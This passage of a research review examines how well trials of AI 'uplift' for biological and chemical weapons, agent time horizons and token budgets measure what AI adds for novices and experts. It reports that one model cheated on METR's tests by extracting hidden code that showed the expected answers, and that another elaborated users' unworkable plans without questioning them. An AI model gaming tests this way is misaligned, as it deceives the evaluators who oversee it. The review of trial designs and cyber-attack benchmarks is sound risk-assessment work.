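- 27 of the 60 had made a wrong selection.
- 4 more had selected correctly but used an approach that could not work.
- The remaining 29 reached the hands-on step with workable choices, and 12 of them succeeded.

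The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, roughly double the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as a maximum, since nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. Those who planned correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the hands-on step too.

If all 60 had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with the 18% of the control arm who actually completed it. The true figure would probably be lower, for the reason just given, but even a much smaller improvement would have reversed the result for cloning.

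In the recount, the last recorded attempt by 31 people had no chance of working, however skilled they were. Another month of practice at the bench would not have helped them unless they also discovered that the plan was wrong. More attempts help only if people can tell why the last one failed, and a novice working alone with a model that keeps giving bad advice may repeat the same mistake. But repeated failure is also a reason to question a plan, and more time would have given people more chances to do so. The wrong advice and the short deadline therefore made each other worse, and their effects cannot be separated using the counts.

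These results also don't show that using the models was worse than having no AI. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, and Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. The two arms also completed the task about equally often. Bad advice explains why AI didn't help with cloning, but it doesn't explain why the control arm found cloning hard too.

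SecureBio had already taken a position on this question. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, Jia, Bostock and Mak warned biosecurity professionals in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. Mak is also an author of the reanalysis. The counts from the notebooks are fairly objective, though, and don't depend on the broader argument.

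The reanalysis's findings about newer models may matter most for anyone using the trial today. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also coped much less well with the badly written prompts that novices tend to write. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Like a benchmark score, this evidence concerns the quality of the advice, not what people would do with it in a laboratory. It is more specific than a benchmark score, though, because it concerns errors that stopped real participants. Better advice would bring more novices to the hands-on step with a workable plan, but 17 of the 29 people who got that far in 2025 still failed.

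## What hours or days of desk work with AI produced

Active Site's participants had to carry out a model's advice by hand, and many failed at that stage. Desk trials omit that stage and last hours or days instead of weeks. In most of them, people with AI did clearly better than people without it.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI or from SecureBio, took their tasks from eight biology benchmarks and recruited two groups of novices. Ten people had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it.

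People in the AI arm could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the answers. They could also have Gemini Deep Research search the web and write a long report, but only once an hour.

The time limits varied widely:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours |
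| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 3 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours |

The maximum of 13 hours therefore applied to a single task, which 15 people attempted. The limit was 90 minutes for 168 of the 210 tasks (80%), which left time for at most two Deep Research reports. Participants could also stop early if they judged they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint.

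Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates how many times more often people with AI were right. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of only about 3.4. The odds of a right answer rose roughly fourfold, from 1:19 to about 1:5. The two ratios are fairly close here because right answers were rare. If 40% of the control arm had been right, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 73%, a risk ratio of only 1.8.

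People with AI still ended up getting about five answers in six wrong, partly because the marking was strict. Many questions list between four and ten statements and ask for all the correct ones, so someone who misjudges a single statement scores nothing. With four statements, guessing would succeed one time in 16, or about 6%. The control arm's score of 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test is therefore close to what guessing could produce on the four-statement questions. People with AI scored 27.7% on that test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

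Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. One of the three was the virology test, where the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so part of the novices' lead may come from the extra time rather than from AI. Time alone can't explain the lead, because novices without AI had the same 90 minutes and did far worse than the experts.

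### How scores changed as people worked

Every 30 minutes, participants had to submit their best answer so far and say how confident they were in it. These interim answers show what the same people would have scored with less time.

With AI, scores rose over time on most of the benchmarks, including World Class Biology and one of the coding tasks, while scores without AI hardly changed. The final level, the absolute gain and the risk ratio therefore all grew over time, so a shorter trial would have understated the effect of AI on these tasks by every measure. When both arms improve steadily and the control arm gradually catches up, the risk ratio shrinks instead.

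People in the control arm may have learned something even though their scores stayed flat. With all-or-nothing marking, a participant can go from two wrong judgements to one and still score zero, which is a floor effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many changes each answer would need to become correct. By this measure too, people with AI were ahead at every checkpoint on all three benchmarks that require several correct statements.

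Early stopping also makes the curves harder to interpret. If people who finished early drop out of the later averages, those averages describe a group that was slower or had harder questions. And on a 90-minute task, a curve built from half-hourly checkpoints has only about three points. It can show that people were still improving when time ran out, but it gives almost no evidence about what a second day or month would have added.

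Long-Form Virology, the task with the longest time limit, was the exception. Scores with AI fell slightly over time, and the AI arm finished with 53.4% against 58.2% in the control arm, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants did the task's six parts in order after two hours of reading. The arms tied on the first part, the AI arm did significantly better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on three others.

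Zhang and colleagues suspect that they gave participants too much information at the start. Everyone received the published paper the task was based on, and finding the right source may be much of what a model would have contributed. The instructions also left out a required part of the answer, and the researchers had to mark the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. Because of these problems, the extra time was probably not the reason AI gave people no visible advantage on this task, even though they had the most time for it.

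### Models alone against people with models

On most of the benchmarks with data for both, the best model working alone outscored novices who could consult several models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A participant who pasted each molecular biology question into the best model and copied its answer could have scored nearly twice the novices' average within minutes.

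This comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because nobody had told them which model was best. The average model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 41.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, almost the same as people with AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, people with AI beat the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%, but that result is shaky. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. People with AI also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but two of the four models tested there had refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the average.

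Where a model alone did much better, lack of time can't have been the main obstacle, because the better answer was available almost immediately. Participants either didn't ask for it or didn't accept it, and their notes suggest some of both. About 80% of those with AI asked a model for a direct answer at some point, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Checking is normally a good habit, but novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may use the extra time to reject a correct answer.

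Overconfidence also limits what a longer deadline could do, because someone who feels certain of a wrong answer has little reason to keep working. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. Confidence ratings among people with AI also clustered between 90 and 100.

These findings fit with the rising scores. People with AI improved as they worked, and more time would probably have brought some of them closer to what the models could do alone. But a group that knew how to use the models could have reached that level at once. For tasks like these, the best model's score is a better guide to what a competent user can achieve than an average novice's score. The model's score is a minimum, since a competent user might also improve on its answer. The trial may therefore understate what determined people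 would gain, but more because of how its participants used the models than because of the time limit.

It is unclear how far this carries over to harder work, such as planning a long project, where people have to work out which questions to ask rather than paste a multiple-choice question into a chat window.

### Planning trials from 2024 to early 2026

Researchers had been testing longer written work since the early models. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 experts and 50 students. People with GPT-4 wrote slightly more accurate and complete answers than people with only the internet, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the trial is mainly useful as a starting point.

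About a year later, Anthropic began to see larger differences in small planning experiments with its own employees and with outside participants supplied by the firm Sepal AI. *Anthropic progress from our frontier red team* reports that groups with Claude seemed to outperform groups with only the internet, but concludes that the models could not reliably guide a novice through key practical steps. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports only "some amount of uplift" for novices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of that period, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* puts the uplift at about 2.1 times. That ratio presumably compares the scores of written plans, so it doesn't mean that people with Claude would have been twice as likely to carry a plan out.

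To test its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, says the groups had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people with Claude, and especially with Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. It says a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and it attributes the change to better models. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

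Anthropic also says that such a trial leaves out the persistence of real attackers. Participants can write a plan in two days, but they don't have time to find out which parts of it fail.

In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, described a trial with more capable participants and a better-defined task. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic also ran the model as an agent and compared the results with those of an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5.

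| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Calendar time | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | not stated | 4.0 |

All the biologists had 16 working hours. The control arms, six people in the newer trial and eleven in the older one, had only the internet. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the newer trial's control arm.

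One result in the table suggests that more calendar time may help. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, who had four days instead of three to use the same 16 hours. An extra night to think may help someone notice a mistake, and Anthropic accepts that the different conditions may explain some of the gap. But with ten people in each group, one or two weak participants could also explain it, and participants were not randomly assigned to three or four days.

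No participant wrote a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. A strict pass mark would therefore show no difference between the models. Counting failures measures partial progress, and the count can fall a great deal before anyone passes. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that about 1 protocol in 3,700 had none. An average of 4.3 would mean about 1 in 136, and an average of 1.8, the level that Anthropic had set in advance as notable, about 1 in 7. Real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, so these numbers only illustrate why a trial with a dozen people can record no successes while the chance of success is rising quickly. Even a protocol with no failures would still have to work in a laboratory, and Anthropic stresses that this gap remains large.

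The five agent runs had between three and five critical failures each and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used the same model. Sixteen hours of work by a typical PhD biologist therefore produced no visible improvement over the model working alone. The best participants did better than any of the agents, with only two critical failures. Five runs is a very small sample, but the result agrees with what Scale AI and SecureBio found among novices using older models.

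A second trial in the same system card gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a scenario for a biological catastrophe. The outside graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. More hours with such a model could produce a longer plan with the same flaw, much as participants in the laboratory trial kept working from wrong choices. All ten biologists had access to the model, so the trial can't show how much it helped them. In the separate exercises, specialists working with the model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios.

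### Results for later models

Anthropic's later tests rely less on individuals working alone. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes one controlled trial of individuals, in which chemists with PhDs worked alone on a chemical-weapons planning task. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Most of those with the model gained a moderate amount, and they did significantly better than the three without it. With only three people in the control group, however, one unusually good or bad chemist would shift its average a lot. For the biological scenario trial, Anthropic replaced individuals with teams of three.

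In September 2026, Anthropic reported expert ratings and an exercise with pairs of people for Claude Mythos 5.1, but no trial comparing individuals with and without the model. It said it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, since they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemistry experts rated it 0, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

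This spread shows how much the ratings depend on who gives them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model but objects that the conclusion rests on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Ratings also can't replace a control arm, because an expert can say that a model saved time, but nobody observes what the same expert would have written without it.

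Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while those who did not tended to carry the errors forward. The model readily revised its plan when someone pointed out a real obstacle. Extra hours should therefore help a person who can spot the problems more than they help a novice.

Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so even the best public evidence on how people's scores change hour by hour comes from models well behind the current ones.

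### Why longer trials do not show the effect of time

In these results, AI seems to help less the longer people work. On 90-minute virology questions, people with AI were right about five times as often as people without it. They had no advantage on the 13-hour task, and Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage after eight weeks in a laboratory. People without AI may catch up if they have long enough, though these results alone don't show that.

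The scores do not support that explanation. The control arm made almost no progress on the short questions, and in the laboratory only 6.6% of participants in that arm completed the core tasks in eight weeks. The control arm did well on the 13-hour task, but everyone had started with the key paper. The longest tasks happened to be those where a chatbot could help less, either because the researchers had already supplied the information or because people had to work with their hands.

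The models also differed. OpenAI's participants had GPT-4, while Anthropic's most recent protocol writers had a model released more than two years later. In Anthropic's trial, switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview removed about a third of the critical failures with the same time allowed. An improvement that large could easily hide the effect of an extra day or two.

The same work can also count as a success on one scoring scale and a failure on another. The biologists with Mythos Preview made far fewer critical errors than those with Opus 4.6, but both groups would have scored zero under the all-or-nothing marking used for the virology questions. Participants ranged from English graduates to biologists with PhDs, who start from different levels and probably need the models for different things.

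To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and the same model, and randomly assign them different deadlines. None of these trials did this. The half-hourly answers that Zhang and colleagues collected are the closest substitute, because the person, the question and the choice of models stay almost constant as time passes. They suggest that stopping people early makes AI look less useful than it is, at least over the first hour or two of answering questions.

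## How AI agents improve with more time, tokens and attempts

Recruiting people to work on the same task for days or weeks is expensive. Researchers can test AI agents over a much wider range of work, because they can start the same model on the same task as often as they like and stop it at any point. They limit each run with an *inference budget*, which is the amount of tokens, tool calls or running time that a model may use on a task. These experiments show how much a model working by itself gains from a larger budget. They are also directly relevant to the threat, since a determined group could run its own agents and pay for far larger budgets than many tests allow.

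### Longer runs, repeated attempts and parallel agents

People can spend more on a task by letting one agent run longer, restarting it from scratch, or running many agents at once. In a longer run, the agent can build on what it has already learned. A fresh attempt loses that progress but may avoid a mistake that held up the previous one. Agents working in parallel can divide the work, or they can make separate attempts, which amounts to repeating the task but takes less time.

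If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, in ten attempts and 88% in twenty. If this formula always held, enough attempts would let a model solve almost any task that it can solve occasionally.

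However, a model tends to fail at the same tasks for the same reasons, so its attempts are not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. Six attempts would actually solve about 66%, and more attempts could not raise that above 67%.

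Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts produce one right answer on average, but a person who picks one of the ten at random still has a 10% chance of being right. Success is usually obvious in a hacking exercise, because the agent either gets into the system or doesn't, but a written plan for laboratory work has no such clear sign of success. Choosing the most common answer can help, but that answer will be wrong if the model has learned something false.

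*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares several of these methods, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and computer security. Larger token budgets substantially improved scores in several of these fields. Letting the model submit more than one answer helped on most benchmarks. The benefit of parallel attempts, and of telling the model whether an answer was correct, varied by benchmark. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed-budget test can increasingly understate what the best models can do.

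Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, makes a distinction that may explain the change. Some models improve with extra computing only up to the largest amount they used on any one task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. Tillman thinks the ability to keep improving is recent, likely to grow, and a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. If evaluators can't assume that a model's score will level off, they have no obvious point at which to end a test.

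### METR's time horizon

METR uses a single number, the time horizon, to summarize how hard a task an agent can handle. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

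The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and the human times are for people new to the project.

The table gives estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. It includes several models that participants used in the trials described earlier.

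| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |

METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, these tasks are about 20 times as long as those o3, one of the main models in Active Site's trial, could finish. The comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer tasks.

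The exact values are much less certain than the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

The human times have a censoring problem like the one in uplift trials. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or failed and makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about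 each project than someone who works on it every day.

Cheating can matter even more than these errors. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the resulting estimates as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. An attacker wouldn't care whether an agent used methods the test forbids, but many of these tricks depend on features that exist only in the test.

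A long time horizon on software tasks also doesn't mean that a model can handle every week-long project. The November update included work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both cases, the model had no automatic way to check whether its work was good.

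### People and agents with the same amount of time

METR's RE-Bench (2024) varied how long agents and people could spend on the same task, whereas the time horizon compares them on tasks of different lengths. It used seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

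Stopping that comparison after two hours would have led to the wrong conclusion about longer projects, because the 2024 agents started quickly and then stopped producing useful ideas, while the experts kept improving. If agents still stalled this way, people without AI might catch up with AI users in a long trial.

Newer models make better use of long runs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models and people choose experiments and interpret the results. They built eight machine-learning research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. Each participant, human or model, decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Participants had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so they resemble the control arm of an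 uplift trial.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little less than half as much computing to reach a comparable score. The advantage experts had on long runs in 2024 no longer holds over this period, though this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would stay ahead over several months.

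Models have also become better at using the later part of a run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved on the test after 30 of the 40 computing hours, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. A larger budget would have added little for those models, so a short test measured them fairly, but the same test would miss more of what newer models can do.

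Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, using a scaffold that required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could idle while waiting for a result. The model used its experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently as before, at a total cost 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this gain could be chance, though efficiency also rose across the three lower levels of reasoning they tested. In the transcripts, the model more often predicted an experiment's result and wrote down when it would abandon the experiment.

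Given equal computing time, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay. Someone with the expert's budget could have paid for about 32 runs and kept the best one. That would probably have worked well on these tasks because each submission received a score.

Both models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested were less efficient without a clear score. On four of the tasks, the models were told that a score existed but were neither shown it nor told how it was calculated. Efficiency fell by at least half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models tried to build their own tests, but those built by Opus 4.5 often predicted the real score poorly.

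People may also be better at judging whether a result is real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Such checks could matter a great deal in a biology laboratory, where the same procedure can work one day and fail the next.

### Token budgets in computer security tests

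Computer security offers the clearest evidence that testing a model with a small token budget can understate its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that extra tokens used to make little difference because models lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models can keep making progress, so the limits that evaluators set to save money now affect the results.

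In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models on two long simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, so each further gain of the same size required many more tokens than the last. A better model made a larger difference than more tokens. With 10 million tokens, the average score on the longer simulation rose from 1.7 out of 32 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

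One of AISI's simulations takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. So every model would have failed a test with a budget of 10 million tokens, including those that could finish the task with more tokens.

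AISI found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs to solve a task rises with the time a human expert needs. It attributes this minimum both to the work itself and to wasted effort. A token limit therefore acts like a deadline in a trial. Any agent that needs more work than the limit allows fails, which lowers success rates most on the longest tasks. AISI has tested the relationship only in software engineering and computer security, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

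Spending more doesn't always help, even within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1, in which agents investigate an attack. Success on Cybench rose with money and tokens because agents could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, finding the right evidence mattered more than searching for longer, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with less spending than some of its competitors.

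In the same work, researchers study different budgets without a separate run for each. They complete one long run and calculate what the score would have been if they had stopped it earlier, much as Zhang and colleagues used half-hourly answers from people. This keeps the model and the task the same at every budget. But it can understate performance at small budgets, because an agent that knew it had little time might have worked differently.

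Giving every model an unlimited budget isn't practical. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It introduces a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The tool can save money on easy questions, but it can't show what an agent would do with a budget nobody has tried.

### When several agents beat one

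Dividing a task among agents makes sense when the parts don't depend on each other. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent split up a research question and sent other agents to search for different parts of the answer at the same time. This system did about 90% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test.

The multi-agent system also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents uses about 15 times as many. A single agent given the same number of tokens might therefore have closed part of the gap.

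*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents in a team have to use tokens to explain their work to each other, and this helps little on a task they can't divide. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already doing fairly well.

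In a smaller comparison in TasteVal (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself instead of leaving the code to a second agent. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the expert baseline when it worked alone and 0.84 times when the work was divided, a difference well within what chance could produce. The single agent cost about half as much. The two-agent setup was meant to isolate skill at choosing experiments, so this result is weak evidence about teams designed to perform as well as possible.

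Extra agents can't always replace extra time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives more rounds of learning, while more computers only allow more experiments in each round. Ten agents can test ten ideas at once, but they can't test an idea that depends on a result they don't have yet. METR makes a similar distinction when it chooses tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it requires a long task to be one that people can't easily divide among themselves.

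### A disputed budget in a biology test

Token budgets have already caused a disagreement about Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. In one automated test, Anthropic compared the model's performance at designing biological sequences with that of people. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens.

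The outside review of that assessment objects that this may have given the people two to ten times more resources. It bases this estimate on a price of $50 per million tokens for a related model and pay of $150 to $250 an hour for researchers in the field. On pay alone, two to three hours would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The range is wide partly because there is no agreed way to compare an hour of a scientist's time with tokens.

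The objection depends on whether the model's score was still rising when its tokens ran out, more than on cost, because a model could be much cheaper than a person and still have all the tokens it can use. Anthropic didn't publish a curve of score against budget that would show this. The reviewers noted that the test had not reached its ceiling, so a larger budget could have raised the score.

The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit. Any of these would be reasonable, and showing how the score changes would be the most informative. The reviewers called the problem possible but not proven, and it did not change their overall verdict. AISI's results can't settle whether the problem is real, because they come from different kinds of work. A task lasting two or three hours may also need far fewer tokens than one that takes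 an expert 20 hours.

### What carries over to trials with people

The results apply fairly directly to computer security, where agents do much of the work themselves and find out within seconds or minutes whether a step succeeded. Newer agents far outpaced the people in RAND's trial, so even if those people had been given several more days with a 2025 chatbot, the trial could still have missed most of what a group could do with a current agent and a large budget.

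Laboratory experiments give feedback much more slowly than software tests, so even an eight-week trial leaves time for only a limited number of attempts. If each independent attempt had a 20% chance of success, three attempts would give a 49% chance of at least one success, and thirty would give 99.9%. An agent might make thirty attempts at a software problem in an afternoon, but a larger token budget doesn't make cells grow faster. Calendar time and the number of people available limit how many attempts a team can make at the bench.

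Planning is different because a model can write hundreds of plans before anyone enters the laboratory, but it is hard to know which one is right. Many people in Active Site's trial attempted cloning with a plan that could not work. If asked again, the same model might have repeated the error, just as GPT-5 failed every time on a third of its tasks. A different or newer model would have been more likely to catch it.

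The people in these trials also used very few tokens compared with agents. Active Site's heaviest user used 1.4 million in eight weeks, less than a twentieth of the 30 million minimum for AISI's 20-hour simulation. The two counts may not include the same things, and a novice reading a chatbot's answers could not use 30 million tokens. But a group could let agents search the literature, compare plans and look for errors while its members worked or slept. Trials in which people only chat with a model leave out that kind of help.

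Most of these experiments have no control arm. A curve of score against tokens can show that scores with AI keep rising, but not how high people could have scored without it. RE-Bench and TasteVal come closer to measuring this because human experts worked on the same problems, but both cover machine-learning research, where an automatic score guided every attempt. Nobody has published a comparable curve for people and agents doing laboratory biology, where each point could take weeks to measure.

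## How much skill and preparation change what users get from AI

Participants in an uplift trial usually get little time to learn the model before the timed task begins. A determined group could spend months preparing. It could find out which requests get good answers, choose which other tools to connect, and build a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can.

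Extra time on the task helps both arms of a trial, so the control arm may catch up. Practice with a model, or a better scaffold, helps only the people who have AI. If it lets more of them succeed, their final success rate, the absolute gain over the control arm and the risk ratio all rise. A fair comparison would still have to give the control arm the same preparation time, because people without AI could use it to study the subject.

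Someone who has built a good scaffold can also reuse it on every later attempt and give it to people who could not have built one themselves.

### Model capability and user skill

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti points out that the result of a trial like Active Site's depends on both the most that the model can do and how well the participants can use it. Suppose that 20% of the AI arm succeed. That may be the most the model could have helped to succeed, however well they used it, or it could have helped 60% succeed but most participants asked the wrong questions. Training the participants would have improved the result only in the second case.

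The two cases also differ in how quickly the result goes out of date. If the model is the limit, the result holds until a better model appears, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. A result limited by the users can become wrong even without a new model, because people learn or somebody releases a useful tool, perhaps months later.

*The Elicitation Game*, a paper on elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in computer security where outsiders reportedly used scaffolds to get more capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

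Active Site did not compare its short course in using AI with a longer one, so the trial can't show how much of the shortfall was due to the users. In the desk trials, models working alone often beat the novices using them, which hints that the users accounted for some of it.

### Early estimates of the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put very different techniques on one scale. They collected published results for methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, showing it a few solved examples, or generating many answers and submitting the best one. For each method, they estimated how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement:

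compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*,

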